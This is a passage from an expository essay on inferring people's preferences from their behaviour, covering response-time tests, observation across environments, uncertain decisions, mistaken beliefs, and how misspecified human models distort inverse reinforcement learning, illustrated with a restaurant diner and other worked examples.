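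Response times help because people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the chronometric effect, in tasks as different as comparing numbers and picking favourite colours. Let pₓ be how often a person chooses x, and let Fₓ(t) be the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good for her as y on average if

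pₓ Fₓ(t) ≥ p_y F_y(t) for every t.

In other words, whenever we stop the clock, she must have chosen x by then at least as often as she has chosen y.

The reasoning is short. If larger utility gaps always produce faster choices, she picks x within t seconds exactly when v is above some threshold z, and picks y within t seconds exactly when v is below −z. The condition therefore means that P(v > z) is at least P(v < −z) for every positive z. The average of v is

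∫ [P(v > z) − P(v < −z)] dz, taken over all positive z,

which cannot be negative if the bracket never is. The observer doesn't need to know which z goes with which number of seconds.

Suppose the diner took her seven desserts after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 seconds. The table compares slow refusals, after 4, 7 and 9 seconds, with quick ones, after 1, 1 and 2 seconds.

| Seconds elapsed | Desserts taken | Refusals, if slow | Refusals, if quick |
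|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If her refusals were slow, then counting from her fastest decision to her slowest, desserts never fall behind refusals. Dessert is therefore better for her on average, if we treat the frequencies from ten evenings as exact. If her refusals were quick, refusals lead at first and desserts later, so the condition doesn't show which is better for her on average. The answer then depends on how decision time relates to utility. The average of v is −0.24 if she takes 4/|v| seconds to decide, but +1.3 if she takes 10 − |v| seconds.

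An analyst who believes in the softmax rule loses nothing by using this test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that whenever the noise is symmetric, as it is under the softmax rule, the condition holds and gives the right preference. It also holds for data from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Independent errors in measuring response times do not usually invalidate the test either.

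Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report in *Time is Knowledge* that the method revealed a preference in slightly more than 60 percent of real choices between snacks, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two snacks that a person never compared. Suppose she prefers both to a third snack. For each of the two, there is a response time within which she chooses it over the third in half of all their trials, and the better snack is the one with the shorter time. Using 31 people's choices between a reference snack and each of 17 others, this method predicted about 80 percent of their other choices correctly, against 74 percent for a logit model. Many of those predictions needed no response times, because one snack beat the reference and the other lost to it. Where response times were needed, 65 percent of predictions were correct,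 rising to 100 percent for the pairs with the largest differences in timing.

The advantage was larger for gambles. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* used two experiments in which people had faced the same pairs of lotteries many times. The method predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices, while none of the four standard models got above 60 percent in either. The standard models also had to assume a formula for people's attitude to risk, so the gap does not come from the noise assumption alone. When the researchers added the stronger assumption that noise has the same shape for every pair, and predicted how often people would choose each lottery, the method lost its clear advantage, and a different standard model beat it in each experiment. In a study of choices between money now and money later, Chabris and coauthors estimated people's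 discount rates from response times alone and got nearly the same rates as from the choices themselves.

The method replaces an assumption about noise, which nobody can observe, with one about speed, which experiments can test. The test above also assumes that speed depends on the utility gap in the same way for both options. This assumption could easily fail at the restaurant, where pointing at a tart may take less time than politely declining one. A deeper problem is that people can also give in to temptation quickly. If the diner grabs a dessert on impulse and hesitates only when she resists, the method will indicate a strong preference for dessert. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses may affect response times independently of utility.

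Benkert and colleagues do apply response times to one kind of distorted choice. About 600 people said whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine. For some the preselected answer was to have it, for others it was not to, and a third group saw no preselected answer. The shares who declined were 30.3, 34.2 and 33.5 percent respectively. The researchers tried to predict the third figure from the first two groups. They assumed that the two defaults push a truly indifferent person equally far in opposite directions, and that she is equally quick to go along with either. Her response time t* is then the one at which

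share who decline within t* when declining is the default = share who have not accepted within t* when accepting is the default.

Both sides equal the share of people who really prefer to decline. Response times gave an estimate of 33.8 percent, which was closer to the true share than the simple average of the two groups (32.3) or an existing method that relies on people who choose against the default (31.5). The defaults had little effect here, so even the worst estimate was only 2 points off. Across random redraws of the samples, response times gave the closest estimate 55 percent of the time.

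The restaurateur could treat the trolley and the advance order as opposing defaults, but he would have to assume that the trolley pushes the diner towards dessert as strongly as ordering in advance pushes her away from it. If the trolley tempts her but ordering in advance does not distort her choice, that assumption is false, and he could not detect the error from her response times.

### The same person in several environments

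Even when an observer knows exactly how a person chooses, many reward functions fit her behaviour, because potential shaping changes the rewards without changing her choices. Watching her in a second environment can rule out many of these functions. This would happen if the observer watched the woman who travels between home and town before the landslide and again after it.

A little algebra shows how much this second environment settles. Suppose she follows the softmax rule with γ = 0.9. Any wrong reward function that fits her behaviour before the landslide must differ from the true one by shaping with some potential Φ₁. If it also fits afterwards, it must differ by shaping with some potential Φ₂ under the new conditions. The difference is the same in both cases, so for every state and action

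0.9 E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = 0.9 E₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state before and after the landslide. Staying at home leads to the same place either way, which gives Φ₁(home) = Φ₂(home). Setting off used to lead to town and now leads back home, which gives Φ₁(town) = Φ₂(home). The potential Φ₁ is therefore the same in both places, and shaping with it only adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless.

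Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general version in 2021. For softmax choosers, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, as does behaviour in one environment under two different discount factors. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown that, for perfectly rational people, an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to learn everything about the reward function that choices could reveal. The observer still cannot learn its scale, because a perfectly rational person acts the same if every reward doubles.

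Observing a person in varied environments thus removes the need to fix some rewards by assumption, the way economists do. The observer must instead assume that the person has the same reward function and chooses by the same known rule in every environment. Without the second assumption, more environments do not separate her goals from her mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped pair fits her behaviour in each new environment exactly as well as the original pair does.

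Observing someone in a new environment can still show which of two particular biases explains their choices. The diner's choices fit both present bias and embarrassment about asking for dessert early. Suppose the restaurateur lets her order in advance by ticking a box on a form instead of asking someone. She should now order dessert on 70 percent of evenings if embarrassment was holding her back, but still on 20 percent if present bias explains her behaviour at the trolley. The result would distinguish the two explanations, provided that the form removes her embarrassment and changes nothing else. But the restaurateur can only design such a test for explanations he has already thought of.

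### Decisions under uncertainty

When people choose without full information, one might expect their goals to be harder to infer. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), found the opposite for yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer. Their example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. (Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so they can add up to 1.) If the test results imply a probability q of a heart attack, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The doctor should therefore treat whenever

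q ≥ c.

A doctor who treats patients exactly when their risk of a heart attack, q, is above 20 percent has a c of 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. If the tests were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then make the same decisions whatever their c, so no amount of data would reveal c.

Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions the observer needs. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to see

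log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases are whose probability lies close to c. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and every probability equally common, that is 74 decisions. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it is 738. No method could do better by more than a constant factor.

This doctor is perfectly consistent, so the observer learns the strength of her preference from the risk at which she starts treating, whereas under the softmax rule he would learn it from her inconsistency. He therefore doesn't need to assume that she chooses partly at random, but he does need to know the probabilities and to assume that she knows them too and minimises expected cost. A doctor who considers both errors equally bad but believes every patient's risk is twice its true value will treat patients whose true risk is 25 percent or more. The observer will then wrongly conclude that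 she considers a missed heart attack three times as bad as a needless treatment.

The observer can still learn c despite some kinds of mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and makes the best decisions she can from those. If the observer knows which data she ignores, he can recompute each probability from the data she uses, and the same formula for the number of decisions applies. If he doesn't know, he may have to work that out too. That requires far more decisions (the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε) and a technical condition that keeps one set of ignored data from being mistaken for another. Laidlaw and Russell also considered assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, without specifying how they fall short. Under that assumption, even unlimited data do not determine c.

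### When the person is wrong about the world

The doctor who overestimates risk shows how beliefs can be mistaken for goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to separate the two when people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Suppose a woman wants a robot to reach a treasure worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge of the map. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure, which is then three steps away. The left edge is a dead end, but she believes that a robot leaving the map there reappears on the right, beside the treasure, so she prefers A.

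An observer who scores each clip only by the rewards it contains gives A −1 and B −2. He predicts everyone will choose A, including people who know it leads to a dead end. Another common method scores each step against the best available step and assumes that the woman knows the map. An observer who uses this method has to explain her choice by a large reward at the left edge, and a robot trained on that reward would go there.

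Marklund and Van Roy use the bootstrapped return, which adds what the person expects to happen after the clip ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

Here V(s_T) is the future reward she expects from the final state, whether or not she is right. She thinks the left edge is one step from the treasure, so V is 9 there, and V is 7 where clip B ends. Clip A scores −1 + 9 = 8 and clip B scores −2 + 7 = 5. If she knew the robot would have to walk six steps back from the left edge, V would be 4 there and clip A would score 3.

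The observer fits r and V together. He can separate them because r counts throughout a clip while V counts only in its final state, so V cancels out when he compares clips that end in the same state. If the woman valued the left edge for itself, she would favour clips that pass through it even when they end somewhere else. Similarly, a chess player who prefers clips in which White captures the queen may only want White to win, and comparing clips that end in the same position would help to show this.

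Their Alignment Theorem gives two conditions under which this works in general. First, some reward function must describe what the person wants over the whole future. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. If both conditions hold, some pair (r, V) reproduces all her comparisons, and in every such pair, r ranks whole futures as she would. In simulations, an algorithm based on this model recovered the reward function from noisy choices even when the simulated person had false beliefs.

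The observer no longer has to assume that the person understands the environment, which matters most for tasks in which the machine has more information than she does. But he must assume that she judges clips by the consequences she imagines and makes no other kind of error. The theorem also requires her to believe that the effects of any clip fade in the long run, which is hard to justify when a clip shows the robot breaking something irreplaceable.

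### Interfering to expose a bias

People often form their beliefs by trying things and seeing how they turn out, and a bias can distort that process too. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success rate she doesn't know. She updates her beliefs sensibly, but based on what she perceives rather than what actually happened. The observer sees only which options she picks.

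Suppose first that her bias is static, so that she sees a success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for one with probability v, whatever she believes. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u = 1 and v = 0.5, options that succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time seem to her to succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those higher rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish the two users by their choices, however long the record. Three methods of classifying simulated users did no better than chance, but an observer who could also see the true outcomes learned to distinguish them.

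Under confirmation bias, by contrast, the user ignores more failures the more she believes in an option, so she may settle on a bad option and never leave it. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. The observer can detect the bias by making her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures is enough to tell the two apart as reliably as the observer likes, if the user is confident enough in the option at the start and her bias is strong enough.

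In simulations, 16 forced rounds were enough to separate the groups well. A gentler version, which let users leave the option whenever they wanted, took 27 rounds but exposed unbiased users to 40 percent fewer failures. The test can fail to detect a static bias. If the user never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she sees forced failures just as the matching unbiased user does, and the two still behave identically. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering is an open question.

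Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away, and they argue that nobody should be allowed to fabricate outcomes. They recommend studying people who have consented, in situations where little is at stake. The test can also reveal a mistaken belief only because the model already assumes that everyone wants successes and that the observer knows what a success is. A restaurateur who served the diner 16 bad desserts and saw her order a seventeenth might conclude that she was ignoring the evidence, but she might come for the waiter's company.

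### Combining sources that disagree

An observer with several kinds of evidence needs a way to put them together. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed one in 2020, called reward-rational choice. They treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour by the robot. If option c stands for behaviour ψ(c), then

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × average reward of ψ(c) under r).

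Someone who demonstrates a task picks one route from all possible routes. Someone who compares two clips picks one of them, and someone who switches the robot off picks stopping over carrying on. Writing a proxy reward, as in inverse reward design, is also a choice, and so is the diner's request to keep the trolley away, which picks an evening without it over an evening with it. The observer no longer needs a separate theory for each kind of feedback, and he can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods. But for each kind he must supply a set of options, a link from options to behaviour and a value of β, and he must assume throughout that people are nearly rational.

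Multiplying the likelihoods from several sources works badly when the model of one source is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may praise toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake. Suppose an observer assumes that toast is worth either 3 more to her than cake, 3 less, or the same, and applies the softmax rule to both her words and her actions. She asks for toast ten times and eats cake ten times. Her words alone favour a preference for toast over indifference by 630 to 1, and her actions alone favour a preference for cake over indifference by the same odds. Multiplied together, the likelihoods favour indifference over either preference by about 27 million to 1, so the observer becomes almost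 certain that she is indifferent, even though neither source supported that explanation.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain when sources conflict. They want the combined distribution to include both original answers and the compromises between them, give roughly equal weight to the behaviours that the two sources recommend, and stay definite about anything on which the sources agree. These aims conflict. For instance, if both sources are wrong in the same way, a robot that trusts their agreement has no reason to check. Their method, which builds on inverse reward design, looks for reward functions that would produce behaviour in between what the two sources recommend. It balanced caution and usefulness well in a simple simulated environment.

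A robot that is unsure in this way can ask questions and avoid actions it can't undo. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour one for $2, a 2-hour one for $6 and a 1-hour one for $9. Each of the middle two is the best choice under some trade-off between price and time, so the program should keep considering all four and ask her before it books. Asking helps here because she may not have thought about the middle two. But if the program asked her about toast and cake, she would probably say toast again, and it would still have to decide whether to go by what she says or what she eats.

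## How much damage a wrong model of the chooser does

No behavioural model describes real people exactly. An observer can start with Boltzmann rationality and refine it as psychologists learn more, provided that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. If small errors can be ruinous, the observer has a stronger reason to report many possible reward functions or look for other evidence. Researchers have proved some results that seem to show small errors are safe and others that seem to show they can be ruinous. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as a small error and what they count as harm.

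### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two behavioural models. Let g be the model that really links a person's reward function to her policy, and let f be the one the observer assumes. If her true reward function is R*, he sees the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, he settles on some R′ that explains this policy under his own model. The assumed model f is robust to g if, for every R′ and R*,

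f(R′) = g(R*) implies that R′ and R* are equivalent.

The definition also requires that f lead to equivalent answers when it is correct, and that it can explain every policy g produces.

Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies. A stricter definition requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others. The standard models tolerate different errors under the two definitions.

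| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong amount of noise |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong amount of noise |

An observer who assumes that a person is perfectly rational treats everything she does as one of her best actions, so any lapse misleads him. Lapses do less damage if he assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Suppose a diner takes her favourite of three desserts on 60 percent of evenings and each of the others on 20 percent, however much she dislikes them. Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe her correctly, because under it she would take a dreadful dessert less often than a mediocre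 one. The observer will still identify her favourite, but he will wrongly conclude that she likes the other two equally.

This is a good argument for the Boltzmann model, but it doesn't cover temptation. If present bias explains the diner's choices at the trolley, the action she takes most often there is not the best one for her.

### Nearly identical policies, opposite goals

An all-or-nothing standard treats a slight error the same as a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure first removes whatever doesn't affect how policies are ranked, namely potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. It then scales both reward functions to the same length and takes half the gap between them.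 A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated.

Suppose the observer's model is off by at most δ, so that for every reward function it predicts a policy within δ of the person's real one. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer is guaranteed to infer a reward function within ε of the person's only if, under the model, any two reward functions more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. No continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous: a slight change in the rewards changes the policy only slightly.

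For example, suppose dessert is worth 0.01 more than no dessert to one diner and 0.01 less to another. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the first takes dessert 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent. Their reward functions are opposites, but their policies differ by only half a percentage point, so a tiny error in the model of how they choose can make the observer mistake one for the other.

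In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers acknowledge that the proof shows trouble only for reward functions very close to zero, and suggest excluding those. But these utilities are measured in units of noise, so a reward function close to zero may describe someone who picks between two pension plans almost at random yet has a great deal at stake. The exclusion seems more reasonable for dessert, since a diner who barely cares loses little if the restaurateur gets it wrong.

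### A discount factor that is off by a thousandth

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a slightly wrong discount factor can keep the ranking of policies from being even roughly right, though they had presumed otherwise in 2023. If potential shaping leaves a model's predictions unchanged, as it does for all three standard models, then with any error in the discount factor, a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

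The woman who moves between home and town is an example. The observer assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 and sees her go to town and stay there. Her true reward function r explains this behaviour, and so does r′, which is r shaped with a potential of 0 at home and 1,000 in town.

| Where she is and what she does | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stays there | 0 | 0 |
| At home, sets off for town | −1 | 899 |
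| In town, stays there | 1 | −99 |
| In town, goes home | −1 | −1,001 |

The value of setting off and then staying in town for good is

−1 + γ/(1 − γ) under r, and 899 − 99 × γ/(1 − γ) under r′.

At γ = 0.9, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 9, and going has a value of 8 under both r and r′, compared with 0 for staying at home. If her discount factor is really 0.901, the fraction becomes 9.101, and the value of going rises to 8.1 under r but falls to −2 under r′. A machine that had adopted r′ and then planned with the correct discount factor would keep her at home. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

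Under r′, going to town is like taking out a loan. She gains 899 at once and then loses 99 a day forever, so a tiny change in how she weighs the future can change whether she should go. Few observers would believe this about a trip to town, and a prior that favours modest rewards would rule it out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For example, if only one step in the whole process carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, and people do make choices with the structure of a loan, such as taking out a mortgage. An error of only a thousandth is also unrealistic, since published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal.

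An error about what actions lead to can do the same kind of damage. Suppose the observer thinks a commuter's bus is on time on 90 percent of days. He can add 1,000 to her reward when it is on time and subtract 9,000 when it is late without changing her average reward per trip, so his model predicts the same behaviour. If the bus is actually on time on only 89 percent of days, the same change lowers her average reward by 100 per trip. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate no error of this kind either. An observer can instead infer people's beliefs along with their goals, as Marklund and Van Roy do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites another such method, which Gong and Zhang proposed in 2020 for learning from comparisons.

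### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. Suppose a person can set a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and let θ be the setting she likes best. An observer sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but a quirk makes her a billion times likelier to choose settings very close to 1 than she would otherwise be. If that band of settings is narrow enough, she still almost never chooses one of them, so the observer's inference is far off even though her policy barely differs from the one he assumed.

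Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model of the chooser can badly distort the inferred reward. For any set of observations, the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to the true one and still give a squared error in the reward of more than half the largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the two models would have to differ exactly at the observed data.

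Their positive result needs two conditions. First, a single value of θ must fit the data best. Second, for every action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c, under both the real policy and the assumed one. This second condition is called strong log-concavity. It implies that if raising θ has made an action less likely, raising θ further cannot make it more likely again. If both conditions hold, then on average over data sets

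(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the assumed probabilities predict her real choices, averaged over the situations she actually encounters. The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting D to a quarter.

The bound depends heavily on the size of c. Suppose dessert is worth 0.41 more to the diner than no dessert. The softmax rule predicts that she will take dessert 60 percent of the time, but the trolley gives her a constant extra push and she takes it 70 percent of the time. The observer infers a value of 0.85, an error of 0.44, and D is 0.022. If he already knows that the value lies between −1 and 1, c is 0.155 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.53. If the value could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0043 and the bound allows an error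 of up to 3.2. c is so small over the wider range because choices that are already almost certain hardly respond to a change in θ.

The conditions can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone relying on the bound in such a case could be catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

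Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. By that measure, the diners with values of +0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical, although one should have dessert and the other should not.

The two groups' results on discounting nevertheless fit together. Hong and colleagues show that a wrong discount factor produces a divergence of at most

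2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / [(1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)].

For the woman and the town, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.901, the limit is 0.4 if her reward function is r, whose largest entry is 1. If it is r′, whose largest entry is 1,001, the limit is about 404, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Requiring a single best-fitting θ would also have stopped the observer from considering both r and r′. A small error in the discount factor is therefore fairly safe if rewards are modest and shaping cannot disguise them.

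### Tests with grids, landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues checked their bound in simulations on three small grids. A traveller could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated travellers underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others gave too little weight to the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the models.

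The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the steering. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly.

To test real behaviour, the researchers recorded 10 people playing a simplified landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then tried models that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. Models with more of the imitation located the pad more accurately.

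This is encouraging, but it covers only one path from a wrong model to the right one. Other models may be just as close to the players' behaviour but wrong in a more harmful direction. The observer also had to infer only a single number, so it had little chance to confuse one goal with another.

### Irrational people can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, separate two things that could make inference hard, a person's irrationality and the observer's mistaken beliefs about it. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and overconfidence about controlling chance. In 20 randomly generated environments, an observer had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. The score was the log loss,

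−log (probability the observer gives to the true reward function),

so lower scores are better.

An observer who knew the exact bias often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With 30-step demonstrations, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer considers four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she values speed enough, and otherwise merges normally. The observer's log loss was 1.383 with the seven-step driver, almost exactly the log 4 = 1.386 of an observer who has learned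 nothing. With the three-step driver it was 0.690, about the same as having two equally likely candidates left.

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments an observer can learn the reward function completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but learn nothing about it from perfectly rational behaviour. This happens when the same action is best under every candidate reward function, and the candidates differ only in how often a Boltzmann-rational chooser would pick a worse action.

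The observer did much worse when it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational. Its log loss was often higher than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept to its prior. This mistake raised the loss far more than differences between biases did. In one grid, a short-sighted traveller took the nearer of two rewards because she couldn't see the farther one. The observer inferred that the farther one could not be much better.

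An inference can have a worse log loss than the prior without being worse to act on, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. If the observer gives the true reward function a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, but he may have settled on a similar function that leads to nearly the same actions. For example, Shah and colleagues' exact planner did well with naive hyperbolic discounters although it modelled them as nearly optimal.

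The observer often beat the Boltzmann assumption by a wide margin when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a heavy discount and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This is consistent with the theorem that no error in the discount factor is safe, because the theorem's worst case depends on large, nearly cancelling rewards, which the random environments excluded. Each of the 64 candidates in those environments consisted of three rewards with four possible values each, and every other reward was zero.

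### Wrong about what she could have chosen

The shopper who never noticed the cheap peanuts followed a sensible rule, but the observer was wrong about her options. Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed set of options differed from hers. They simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. Regret here is the reward a robot loses by not knowing the person's real options.

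| Best option available to her? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The averages in the last two rows come from a minority of bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

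Adding options to the set the robot assumes can help when the person already had the best one. She would have chosen the same route from the larger set, so the robot correctly learns that she also prefers it to the extra routes. The first two rows also cancel exactly when a person would make the same choice from set A as from set B. If she has A and the robot assumes B, its regret is its performance under A minus its performance under B. Swapping the sets reverses the sign, so the average is zero if both cases are equally likely.

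Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, because people often overlook options that an observer can see. To test a more realistic bias, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered other routes. The best of the routes she considered crossed lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose she knows of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot leaves out the route she rejected and assumes she could also have picked shorter, safer ones. Of the routes the robot considers, hers is the longest and has the most lava, so it infers that she likes long routes and lava. Including the rejected route would have corrected this, because it is the only evidence that she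 was trying to avoid lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a larger set is more likely to include whatever the person turned down. This makes the reversal less likely but does not protect the peanut shopper. If she would have preferred the cheap packet, her case falls in the fourth row, where adding options caused moderate harm on average.

### Where the results really disagree

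Most of these findings are compatible. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee covers every reward function, and the successful simulations use only a few ordinary ones. Hong and colleagues find that errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate, and Chan and colleagues find that they are severe when the model is very inaccurate. In practice, the damage depends on how far real people are from the Boltzmann model.

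An observer cannot answer that by checking how well his model fits. The divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound compares the real and assumed policies at the person's true reward function, which the observer doesn't know. The embarrassment model fits the diner's choices perfectly. But if present bias is the real explanation, dessert leaves her worse off by 2.77. At that value, the embarrassment model predicts she will take dessert on about 6 percent of trolley evenings, but she takes it on 70 percent. The divergence is about 1.4, more than 60 times as large as in the example of the constant push. The restaurateur cannot detect it from his records.

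The theorists Skalse and Abate argue that even very accurate models may not make inference reliable, so people should use IRL cautiously and check its results by other means. Hong and colleagues, the experimenters, see every improvement in the model as progress. The evidence favours Hong and colleagues when an observer has the right kind of model, modest rewards and few candidate goals, but it favours Skalse and Abate when he could be wrong about the kind of bias, as the restaurateur could.

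### What evidence from people would settle it

Nearly all of these experiments used simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers need to know what a person really wants in order to score an inference. If they ask her, they need another behavioural model to interpret her answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ends by recommending more empirical work.

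Researchers can get around the problem by setting the rewards that people pursue. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. People compare short clips of the game. As in the treasure example, the usual model assumes that they consider only the points in each clip, while a rival model assumes that they judge the decisions made in it.

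The two models can make opposite predictions. Suppose the goal is five moves away. In clip A, the car drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The usual model applies the softmax rule to these totals and predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer A. But the best possible finish gives an overall score of 41 after A and 45 after B, so the moves in A lose 4 points and those in B lose none. The rival model predicts that only 2 percent of people will prefer A.

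Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in earlier work by Knox and coauthors (2022), the rival model described people's comparisons better and led to more accurate reward functions. This is direct evidence from human data that a wrong model distorts the inferred reward, at least when people judge sequences of actions. The difference between the models largely disappears for single chatbot answers, where nothing follows the choice.

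In their own experiments, the researchers tried changing how people answered instead of changing the model. Showing participants the relevant totals, or training them to use one of the models, brought their answers close to whichever model the researchers had chosen. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. But when participants had to apply their training to a new game, they no longer followed either model, possibly because they were tired. Outside games, there is a further risk that people who have learned to apply a formula may stop expressing concerns that it leaves out.

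In a decisive experiment, researchers would pay many people according to known rewards, infer those rewards from their behaviour under several models, and let a machine act on each result. They would measure the reward lost in the original task and in a changed one, and report the worst cases as well as the average. If using the Boltzmann model lost little reward even for the people it described worst, the case for more complicated models would be weak. If it lost a lot, researchers could test whether knowing the kind of bias was enough to fix the problem, as it was in simulations. No published study seems to have done all of this.

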